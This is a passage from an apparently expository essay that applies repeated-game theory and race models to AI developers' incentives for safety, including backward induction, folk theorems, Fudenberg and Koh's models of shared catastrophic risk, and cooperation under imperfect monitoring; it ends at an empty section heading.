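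Uncertainty about the future need not make free-riding worse, even though investors usually wait longer to make irreversible decisions when the future is uncertain. In *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, Ferrari, Riedel and Steg (2018) solved one model with irreversible contributions exactly and found that uncertainty and irreversibility did not change the degree of free-riding. But the contributors in their model take one another's plans as given and do not respond to departures from them, so the model leaves out the effect that raised the final stock from 0.200 to 0.231.

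Uncertainty also makes it more useful to see the stock. Suppose that in the two-stage game a random shock, zero on average, raises or lowers the stock between the stages. Firms with fixed plans cannot adjust, so the shock adds half its variance to each firm's expected cost. Firms that respond do more when the shock raises the stock and less when it lowers it, so the shock adds only a ninth of its variance. If the shock's standard deviation is more than about 0.11, or 11% of the starting stock, both firms are better off responding, even though they still free-ride on each other and leave a larger stock on average.

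## Can a longer horizon restore safety?

Firms that respond only to the size of a shared harm cannot single out whoever added to it for punishment. If they also remember what each firm did, they can punish a firm next year for cutting safety this year. Whether that threat works depends on how long the firms expect to keep interacting. We assume for now that every firm sees all past choices exactly.

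### A known last round

Suppose the four firms in the running model choose their safety levels once a year for ten years. They agree on 4 units each, the industry optimum, and threaten to drop back to 1 unit, the level each would choose on its own, if anyone cheats.

The threat is empty in year ten, so the agreement unravels from there back to year one, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last year. This reasoning, called backward induction, would work equally well for a thousand years. It requires that everyone knows which year is the last and that the stage game has only one equilibrium, so that nothing the firms do in the last year can serve as a reward or a punishment.

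### No last round

Suppose the game has no known end and each firm follows a trigger strategy, providing 4 units as long as every firm has always done so, and 1 unit forever after any firm provides less. The table shows a firm's yearly gain in the three situations that matter, first for four firms and then for *n* firms. Gains are in units of (*s*·*b*)²/*c*, which is $1 million in the example.

| | Four firms ($ million) | *n* firms |
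|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate:** all provide the industry optimum | 8 | *n*²/2 |
| **Deviate:** one firm cheats and the rest do not | 12.5 | *n*² − *n* + 1/2 |
| **Revert:** all provide what suits them alone | 3.5 | *n* − 1/2 |

A firm that cheats gains 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 once. From the next year on, it loses 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 every year, which is worth 4.5·*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain if *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible for the same reason as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

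In this model with *n* firms, the gain from cheating and the yearly loss afterwards are both (*n* − 1)²/2, so the threshold is 1/2 for any number of firms. Each firm in a larger industry is expected to provide more safety, so it gains more by cheating. But it also loses more afterwards, because more rivals reduce their safety and each reduces it by more.

The threshold differs in other games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives the general formula for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the reverting payoff. For the two firms with a safety programme costing 150, the threshold is (100 − 25)/(100 − 0) = 0.75.

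Firms that are too impatient for the industry optimum can still do better than in a single round. The four firms can sustain *x* units each if *δ* ≥ (*x* − 1)/6, so a discount factor of 0.25 supports 2.5 units. A discount factor of 0.9 would support 6.4, but the firms have no reason to go beyond 4, where their profit peaks. They cannot sustain the efficient 10 units at any discount factor, because each would lose $10 million a year at that level and would be better off returning to the single-round level.

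### When the number of firms matters

The cancellation depends on the quadratic cost curve. With a steeper curve (*k* = 3), the threshold falls from 0.47 with two firms to 0.40 with sixteen, so cooperation gets easier as the industry grows. With a flatter curve (*k* = 1.5), it rises from 0.56 to 0.65.

Unequal stakes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose again that one firm bears 25% of the harm and three bear 5% each. At the industry optimum, all four provide 4 units, and a small firm saves $8 million but spends $8 million, so it gains nothing. If everyone reverts, the large firm still provides 2.5 units for its own sake, and a small firm gains about $1.9 million a year. Because a small firm prefers that outcome, the threat of it wouldn't deter the firm from cutting its provision, however patient it is. To get the small firms to cooperate, the large firm would have to pay them or ask less of them.

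A larger industry may also find it harder to notice who cheated, which the assumption of perfect observation rules out.

### What the folk theorems prove

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general version of this threat. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the stage game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to revert to the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. With three or more players, the result also requires, roughly, that the group can reward and punish its members separately.

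In the running model, the worst that three firms can do to the fourth is to provide no safety. The fourth can still provide 1 unit for itself and gain $0.5 million. Patient firms can therefore sustain any common level that gives each of them more than that, from about 0.13 to 7.9 units. The theorem does not predict which level they will choose. Providing 1 unit each every year remains an equilibrium however patient the firms are, and patient firms can also sustain lower levels.

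Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments are harsher than reverting but need not last forever. Suppose the four firms respond to any cheating by providing no safety for one year and then return to 4 units each. The cheater gains 4.5 but loses the next year's 8, so the punishment deters cheating if *δ* is at least 0.56. Each firm would rather provide 1 unit than nothing, so the threat would not normally be credible. The firms make it credible by restarting the punishment if anyone provides safety during the punishment year. A firm that did so would gain 0.5 but lose another 8.

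All these punishments involve cutting safety, so they also harm outsiders. A year at 1 unit of safety per firm instead of 4 costs outsiders $72 million. If the threat works, no firm ever carries it out, but a misunderstanding could trigger the punishment.

### If the firms can forgive

After someone has cheated, all four firms would gain by ignoring it and going back to 4 units. If they expect to do that, the threat won't deter cheating. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it holds despite this temptation, though they define the term in several ways.

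One solution is to make the punishment profitable for those who impose it. Suppose the cheater must provide 6 units for a year while the other three provide 1 each. The three then gain $8.5 million each instead of $8 million, so they have no reason to forgive. The cheater loses $9 million that year. It could instead provide 1 unit and gain $3.5 million, but it would then face the same penalty the next year. It accepts the punishment if *δ* is at least 0.74. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that meets one version of the test if the players are patient enough.

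The number of firms matters here too. With ten firms, compensating the other nine in this way would take about 42 units from the cheater instead of the agreed 10, and the cheater would accept only if *δ* were at least 0.95. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied a linear Prisoner's Dilemma among countries and required agreements to be rational for the group as well as for each member. Only a "small" number of countries can then sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, the limit can be below three or it can be 200 or more.

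### Finite games that do not unravel

Backward induction fails if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the two firms, with the programme costing 150, also decide each year whether to share reports of near-accidents. Each firm gains 100 if both share, and a firm that shares alone loses 10. It is an equilibrium for both to share and also for neither to share, so the firms can make sharing depend on what happened in earlier years.

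In year ten neither firm pays for safety, but they share reports if both have paid in every earlier year. A firm that doesn't pay in year nine gains 75 that year and loses 100 the next, a loss worth 90 at a discount factor of 0.9. Both therefore pay every year through year nine. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, with a long enough horizon, players in games of this kind can come close to any outcome that the infinitely repeated game allows.

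Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found exactly when this works. Only one player needs to have two equilibria with different payoffs, provided that player's conduct can then reward or punish a second player, and so on through the rest. The running model fails at the first step because its stage game has a single equilibrium. The threat to stop sharing reports has the same weakness as other threats, because in year ten both firms would rather share, regardless of what happened earlier.

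Cooperation can also survive when players are unsure what kind of rival they face. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models a player who believes there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the other player is not restricted in this way, defecting unprovoked would reveal that and end cooperation. It therefore imitates tit for tat until the end is near, and its opponent cooperates too.

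The number of rounds with any defection then has an upper limit, however long the game is. Suppose two firms in the running model choose between 1 and 2 units, and one thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is a copier. The formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that, in equilibria that cannot be improved for both firms, they cooperate whenever more than 83 rounds remain. That guarantees at least 917 rounds of high safety in a 1,000-round game, but none in a ten-year race with yearly choices. The limit is loose, however. In one example from Kreps and colleagues, it allows ten rounds of defection when defection should occur only in the last round.

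Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other might prefer to cooperate with a cooperator. This may better describe AI companies, whose founders often profess such motives. Cooperation then requires each player to be unsure about the other, and even so it is only one possible equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin show more generally that a small chance of the right kind of irrationality can support almost any outcome, so doubt about a rival does not favour safety in particular.

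Players may also be unsure when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation can survive even if they always know the number of rounds to within one, and almost always know it exactly, as long as that number is not common knowledge.

### What horizon does a technology race have?

The discount factor can also account for the chance that there will be another round. If a disaster that would end the industry has probability *q* each year, the effective discount factor is *δ*(1 − *q*), because firms earn next year's profits only if the industry survives. With *δ* = 0.9, cooperation would end at an annual risk of 17% in the game with a threshold of 0.75, and at 44% in the running model. This calculation assumes that firms cannot change the risk. If reverting to low safety would raise it, they have more reason to avoid reverting.

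Winning a decisive prize, such as a lead that no rival can close, also ends the game. If everyone knows when somebody will win it, that date acts as a last round and cooperation unravels. If the date is uncertain, the prize lowers the effective discount factor, as a possible disaster does. A 10% yearly chance that someone wins and a 5% yearly chance of disaster together reduce a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.77. If the firms' stakes also grow by 10% a year, the factor rises back to 0.85, because the future profits a cheater would lose are larger than those it can gain today.

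By these figures, a race has a long enough horizon to sustain the agreement in the running model. But a prize also increases the gain from cheating. Suppose the firms choose between 4 units and 1, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody wins the prize, and a firm that cheats alone raises its own chance of winning by one percentage point that year. With *δ* = 0.9 and no risk of disaster, the agreement breaks down if winning is worth over about $1.5 billion more than losing. That difference is large compared with the yearly gain of $8 million from cooperating, but it is small for a lead in AI.

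The chance of another round may also fall over time. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which this chance falls gradually towards one half but the game has no last round. Players get 2 each if they cooperate, 0 if they do not, and 5 for cheating. With these payoffs, cooperation requires at least a 0.6 chance of another round, so it must fail at some point, and by backward induction players do not cooperate in any earlier round either. If cheating gives 4 instead, the required chance is 0.5 and patient players can cooperate.

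This kind of unravelling is less of a danger when firms can adjust their safety by small amounts. Suppose the chance of a second year is 1/2, the chance of a third after that is 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, with no other discounting. The four firms in the running model can still sustain 2.5 units each in the first year, 1.75 in the second and 1.375 in the third. Going slightly beyond 1 unit barely lowers a firm's own payoff, while the same small step by its three rivals raises that payoff much more, so even a small chance of another year supports some cooperation. If the firms knew that the second year was the last, they would provide 1 unit in both years.

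### A race with a set number of rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) centres its model on the length of a race in which two developers have to complete *W* rounds of work. A safe developer pays 1 per round for precautions. An unsafe one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. In each round the developers divide a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins 10,000. Their possible strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and tit for tat, and they tend to copy whichever earns more per round.

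In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they are better off both being safe only if *p* exceeds 33%. But safe strategies have the advantage over unsafe ones only if *p* exceeds 78%, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, the developers face a dilemma, and rules that require safety would help them. Tit for tat does no better than unconditional safety, because by the time a developer using it responds, its rival is ahead and will win the prize.

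In a very long race, the yearly market matters more than the prize, and tit for tat has time to work. If nobody outside the race detects unsafe work, unconditional safety has the advantage over unsafe development only when *p* is above 64%, but tit for tat has it when *p* is above 25%. When *p* is 60%, for example, both developers are always better off if both are safe, but unsafe development has the advantage over tit for tat unless the race lasts more than about 2,860 rounds.

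Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can also do harm. In a long race, safety is better for the developers as a group only if *p* exceeds 50%. Between 25% and 50%, they are more careful than is best for the group, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk. But this advice measures welfare only by the developers' average earnings. If outsiders bear much of the damage, society may want precautions even where the developers would do better without them.

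The main version of the model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. In an extension, an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys its careful rival's earnings. In the long race, this raises the risk at which tit for tat gains the advantage from 25% to 50%, because being careful no longer protects a developer from its rival's mistakes. It makes no difference in the short race, where a safe developer has already lost the prize to its unsafe rival and has little left to lose. Adding developers makes the short race worse. With five, the dilemma persists up to a risk of 94%, rather than 78%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

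The threat in this model is weaker than in the running model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same payoffs per round, with two unsafe developers earning 2 each and two safe ones earning 1 each. Mutual unsafe development is the worse outcome only because of the risk that builds up over the whole race. A developer that retaliates with unsafe work therefore punishes its rival mainly by taking back some market share.

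Which case fits AI depends on whether the race has a finishing line, and Askell and colleagues doubted that it does. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise criticises existing models for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all prizes. If several developers keep selling competing systems for decades, their situation is closer to the long race, where a firm that cuts corners faces its rivals' response.

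## Will firms slow down if a disaster would ruin them all?

A disaster that ended the AI industry would cost every developer all of its future profits, so even a firm that cares only about profit has some reason to slow down. Whether it does depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

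These remarks could describe either a free-riding problem or a coordination problem. In a free-riding problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm would break a pause even if every other firm kept it. In a coordination problem, such as the airline baggage example, a firm would keep the pause if the others did, and is only afraid of stopping alone.

Fudenberg and Koh have written two papers on firms that share the risk of ruin, and they find both problems, at different levels of risk. The results below assume that each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. (The papers also show that slow news, hidden progress and distrust make restraint harder.)

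### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed and cannot restart once they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that depends on how advanced the leader is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

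Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is considering another month of development. If the month would permanently raise its profits by 3%, continuing is worthwhile at a 2% chance of losing them all, but not at a 4% chance. A firm therefore stops when the proportional gain in profit from going further equals the hazard rate. The size of its future profits does not affect when it stops, because a more valuable firm has more to lose from a disaster but also gains more from a 3% increase.

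In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for market share. A firm with technology *x* earns its share of a prize proportional to e^(0.3*x*). Its share against a rival with technology *y* is e^(*γx*)/(e^(*γx*) + e^(*γy*)), where *γ* measures how strongly a lead attracts customers. The hazard rate is 0.2·e^(0.4*x*) when the leader has technology *x*.

If *γ* is 0, the firms split the market equally whatever they do. Progress then raises their profit only by growing the prize, at a rate of 0.3, so they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3, at a technology level of about 1.0. Stopping there is also best for the industry as a whole at any value of *γ*, because any market share one firm gains comes from the other.

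If *γ* is 1, a firm that is level with its rival also expects to gain market share, which adds 0.5 to the proportional gain. It would keep advancing until the hazard rate reaches 0.8, at a technology level of about 3.5. This calculation holds the rival's technology fixed. But the rival is advancing just as fast, so neither firm gains share and both overestimate the gain from advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the technology beyond this point. If one firm stops at 3.5, the other sees it stop. The second firm's calculation assumes that its rival stays put, which is now true, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and both prefer that to going on. Hirshleifer made a similar argument about acting in turn under the weakest link.

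There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. In the example it stops at about 1.9, which is above the industry optimum because it is still taking customers from its rival. In any equilibrium, the last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the starting point, and in the model a more advanced rival makes further progress proportionally more valuable. The firms cannot stop together any earlier than the monopolist would, because each would gain by continuing alone once the other had stopped.

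The table shows what these limits mean when *γ* is 1. The probabilities follow from adding up the hazard along the way.

| | Technology reached | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry optimum** | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| **Lower limit** | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| **Upper limit** | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The model has many equilibria between the two limits. Fudenberg and Koh calculate one in which a designated firm stops first. With *γ* = 1, that firm waits until 3.5, and both firms stop there. At their discount rate of 0.1, each firm's expected profits are then 27% lower than if neither had advanced. When a lead matters much more to customers, the designated firm stops earlier and its rival goes somewhat further, but not as far as the upper limit.

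The problem the firms face therefore depends on the hazard rate. Below 0.3, both firms benefit from going further. Between 0.3 and 0.8, they would jointly prefer to stop, but each would carry on if the other stopped, which is a free-riding problem. Above 0.8, each wants to stop if the other does, which is a coordination problem. Firms solve it when they can clearly observe each other.

The limits can be much closer together when rivalry is milder. In another example, better technology lowers the firms' costs and they compete by choosing how much to produce. The limits are 0.51 and 0.59, and the chance of disaster is about one in four. The industry optimum is still lower, because the firms would jointly do best by not advancing at all.

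All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the risk instead stays at the level the technology has reached, a firm that stops is still exposed to it, so only the added risk from going further gives it a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then stops when its proportional gain equals the ratio of the rate at which the hazard is growing to the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the market-share example that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so a firm with a proportional gain of 0.8 would never stop. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology would prolong the race, because firms that already expect to be ruined have less to protect.

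### Pausing and starting again

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that can resume work after a pause, as AI companies can. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge supports. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The risk continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capability to what safety knowledge supports.

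A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes (1 − *g*) more units of progress per unit of time, and each firm's profit rises by *α* − *β* for every unit they both gain. Racing together is therefore better for both than pacing together if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Because the actual hazard may grow during a race, the paper uses an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual one.

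A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different calculation. The rival's progress lowers the firm's profit either way, so by slowing down the firm gives up the full *α* for each unit of progress it forgoes. Racing is its best reply if the effective hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. The last column of the table uses an example from the paper with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Equilibria | Effective hazard | In the example |
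|---|---|---|
| **Only racing** | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 |
| **Racing and pacing** | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| **Only pacing** | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 |

The example has a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, so both equilibria exist. From a tie on the safety line, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. To put these numbers in years, suppose firms discount the future at 10% a year. One unit of time is then 30 years, and the effective hazard is 3% a year. Pacing is worth 12 years of current profit, and racing is worth 10.3.

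Pacing is an equilibrium because if one firm started racing, its rival would immediately race too. The first firm would never gain a useful lead, and its payoff would fall from 0.400 to 0.345. Racing is also an equilibrium, although both firms would be better off pacing.

When firms can resume, there is no longer a zone where they would jointly prefer restraint but cannot sustain it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped cannot respond if its rival continues, which makes continuing attractive, whereas in the second model it can respond immediately. Pacing is then an equilibrium whenever it is worth at least as much to the firms as racing. Fudenberg and Koh also support pacing with a threat like those in repeated games, in which both firms race forever after any departure from it. If firms observe each other perfectly, they fail to pace in the middle region only because they fail to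 coordinate.

Firms will also pace only if safety has not already fallen too far behind. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety line. If two level firms pause, they remain exposed until safety catches up. By my calculation from the paper's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time, or 3.7 years on the same conversion. Firms that start far enough ahead of safety to face a longer wait will race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started on the line.

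### Low risk and certain disaster

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no firm can be persuaded not to race. If a firm races from the safety line, its rival cannot go any faster, so the rival can neither overtake it nor add to the risk. If the rival slows down, the racing firm earns more. Racing therefore guarantees the firm at least the value of a joint race, which is more than the value of pacing when the hazard is below the cutoff. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever threats or promises they make.

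A low hazard rate still leads to disaster if the race never ends. With a constant hazard of 0.4 in the example, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400, so both firms race and a disaster is certain eventually, after an average of 2.5 units of time, or 75 years on the same conversion. With a hazard of 0.6, the firms could pace and never have a disaster. Making the technology somewhat less dangerous can therefore make a disaster more likely, although the firms are better off.

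### Why slowing down alone fails

In both models, only the leader's technology creates risk. If a firm is level with a rival that keeps racing, slowing down puts it behind without making anyone safer. A leader that slows down makes the industry safer, but only until its rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a brief slowdown is worth to a leader in the example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts on the safety line, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If it paces until the rival draws level and then races, it avoids all risk for 0.2 units of time but loses its lead. That is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows down.

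Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why a shared disaster may not deter firms at all. Firms already in a race that only one can win assume their rivals will press on, so they expect the same loss from a disaster whether or not they slow down, and it doesn't affect their decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's models it does, because a firm's restraint can change what its rival does or at least postpone the danger. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, which turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game.

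In Gan's model of three laboratories, each lab's research adds to the risk separately, so one lab can lower the risk by slowing down. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one they would get if all three slowed to that pace. But a voluntary pledge by all three to do so would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan's labs choose one speed for the whole race, so they cannot respond to a rival that breaks the pledge. This gives them a free-riding problem, whereas the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a coordination problem.

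Which description fits AI depends largely on how fast a company could respond. A developer that kept its chips and staff during a pause could restart quickly, while one that sold its computing power or lost its researchers would be closer to a firm that has stopped for good.

### More than two firms

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to larger industries. If one firm stops there, the others see it and stop in turn, each knowing that the remaining firms will see it stop. The last firm then prefers to stop as well. But the limit is higher with more firms, so the shortfall in safety there is larger. In the market-share example with *γ* = 1, each of four level firms has three quarters of the market left to win, compared with half for each of two. Going from two firms to four raises the upper limit from 3.5 to about 4.1 and the chance of disaster there from 78% to 88%, while the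 industry optimum stays at 1.0.

One firm's decision to stop could also fail to make others stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if firms close behind the leader also add to the risk, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the rest, which may encourage them to continue for longer.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Firms in these models do not know when a disaster will strike, but they know the hazard rate exactly and agree on it. Research on climate treaties suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters a great deal. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that triggers it and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse.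 *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* describes this as a coordination game turning back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg add that, in theory, collective action succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails when it is large, with a sharp dividing line between the two.

In the market-share example, if both firms knew that disaster would strike at a technology level of exactly 3, they would stop just short of it and face no risk, because they would lose everything by going further. When they don't know the threshold, each small step adds only a small risk, and they can end up at 3.5 with a 78% chance of disaster.

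Disagreement about the hazard makes matters worse. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is half what its rival thinks it is. If the rival stopped at 3.5, the more optimistic firm would carry on alone to about 4.4, so the rival could no longer end the race by stopping. Estimates for AI differ by much more than a factor of two. Gan collects estimates ranging from 75% for a rapid takeoff with little safety work to medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These are answers to different questions, but firms that disagreed this much could easily place themselves in different regions of the model, where one would see a reason to pace and the other wouldn't.

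### What the firms leave out

Neither model counts harm to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they bore some of the social losses. The omission matters most where risk is low and racing is in the firms' own interest. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing instead of pacing raises each firm's value by only about 4%. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster would exceed about 35% of the two firms' combined value, pacing is better for firms and outsiders taken together, assuming that outsiders discount the future as firms do and gain nothing from faster progress. An agreement between the firms would not help, because they already have the outcome they prefer.

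Cooperation can even add to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is low enough relative to the gains from progress, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety line. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but the public bears a risk that pacing would have avoided entirely.

Safety knowledge in the second model also advances by itself, without any spending by the firms, and its speed strongly affects the outcome. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium in the example at *g* = 0.5. At *g* = 0.7, pacing is also an equilibrium, and at *g* = 0.9, racing no longer is, because firms give up so little by waiting for safety. If the hazard instead rises from zero in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

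In reality somebody has to pay for this progress, which brings back the public-goods problem. If two firms are pacing, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each firm's value from 0.400 to 0.417, whoever paid for the research. Each firm would count only its own gain, which is half of the industry's, so both would spend too little on safety research even while holding their capabilities to a safe level. If two firms are racing under a constant hazard, faster safety progress is worth nothing to them, because they will stay above the safety line anyway. They would pay for it only if they expected it to change how they compete.

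The labs in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

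## What changes when firms cannot see what their rivals are doing?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can hold back because each immediately sees what the other does. Real developers see much less. Safety work happens mostly inside a company, the company may use its best models internally before outsiders hear of them, and damage such as lost public trust is hard to trace to any one firm. A firm may learn about its rivals' safety effort, their capability, or only the harm they all share, and that information may be late or wrong.

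### Cheating that comes to light late

Suppose again that the four firms in the running model agree on 4 units of safety each and threaten to drop back to 1 unit if anyone cheats. A cheater gains $4.5 million a year until the others notice, and from then on it loses $4.5 million a year compared with keeping the agreement. If the others take *k* years to notice, the gain is worth 4.5·(1 − *δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*) today and the loss is worth 4.5·*δ*^*k*/(1 − *δ*). The threat deters cheating if *δ*^*k* is at least 1/2, which is the same as

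*δ* ≥ 2^(−1/*k*)

The discount factor required to sustain cooperation is 0.50 if the other firms notice cheating after one year, 0.84 after four and 0.92 after eight. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can therefore sustain cooperation with a delay of up to six years. For the two firms with a safety programme costing 150, the limit is two years, because cheating gains them 75 a year and the punishment costs them only 25.

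A longer delay in detecting cheating weakens the agreement but does not end it. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the four firms can sustain up to 1 + 6*δ*^*k* units each, where *δ* is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 3.6 units for a delay of eight years and 1.7 for a delay of twenty.

### Evidence that can mislead

Suppose instead that the firms never see one another's safety work, even after a delay, and learn only whether a serious incident happens during the year. Each firm chooses either 4 units of safety work or 1. The chance of an incident is 10% if all four firms choose 4 units and 40% if one of them cheats by choosing 1. An incident does not reveal which firm cheated.

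If the firms ignored incidents, cheating would go unpunished. They therefore have to respond to each incident by dropping to 1 unit for a while, even though in equilibrium everybody knows that nobody cheated. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest response that deters cheating is eight years. An incident happens on average every ten years of cooperation, so the firms spend about 44% of the time at low safety. Each year at low safety costs outsiders $72 million.

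*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cartels that face uncertain demand and whose members cannot see how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member has sold too much or only that customers are buying less. The cartel can survive if its members respond to any price below a certain level by competing for a few periods before they cooperate again. Price wars then break out occasionally even though no member cheats.

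The loss from these false alarms depends on how much cheating raises the chance of an incident. Let *p* be that chance when everyone is careful and *q* the chance when one firm cheats. To deter cheating, the punishment must be severe enough that a cheater expects to lose at least 4.5 from the added risk of triggering it, *q* − *p*. Careful firms face the same punishment with probability *p*, so they lose at least 4.5·*p*/(*q* − *p*) a year. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4, this minimum loss is 1.5, which lowers each firm's average gain from 8 to 6.5. Greater patience would not reduce the loss as long as the punishment falls equally on all four firms. If cheating less than doubles the chance of an incident, the loss exceeds 4.5 and the agreement is worth nothing.

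The shared harm may be very weak evidence that a rival has cut its safety. In the running model, a firm that cuts its safety from 4 units to 1 raises the expected harm from $840 million to $870 million, or 3.6%. If incidents rose in the same proportion, firms could not use them to enforce the agreement.

Firms can avoid most of the loss if the evidence points to a particular firm. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can come close to full efficiency despite unreliable public signals, if those signals statistically distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The group can then shift payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of making everyone worse off.

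Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, applied the theorem to firms that have promised to disclose security breaches to one another. Each firm would rather hide its own breaches, so the stage game is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. An outside monitor rates each firm separately and sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose two firms can each save 1 by hiding breaches, and a monitor flags 60% of firms that hide something and 10% of honest ones. In Naghizadeh and Liu's scheme, nothing changes if the monitor flags both firms or neither. If it flags only one, that firm loses future payoffs worth 1/(0.6 − 0.1) = 2 to the other. A firm that hides its breaches therefore expects to lose exactly the 1 it saves. If both firms are honest, neither loses anything on average, because each receives the 2 as often as it loses it.

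A less accurate monitor requires larger transfers, and firms accept those only if they are patient enough. Without a common monitor, no firm knows what the others suspect, so firms struggle to coordinate a punishment. Naghizadeh and Liu show that patient firms can still cooperate if they have a platform for reporting their suspicions to one another.

### News that a rival has stopped

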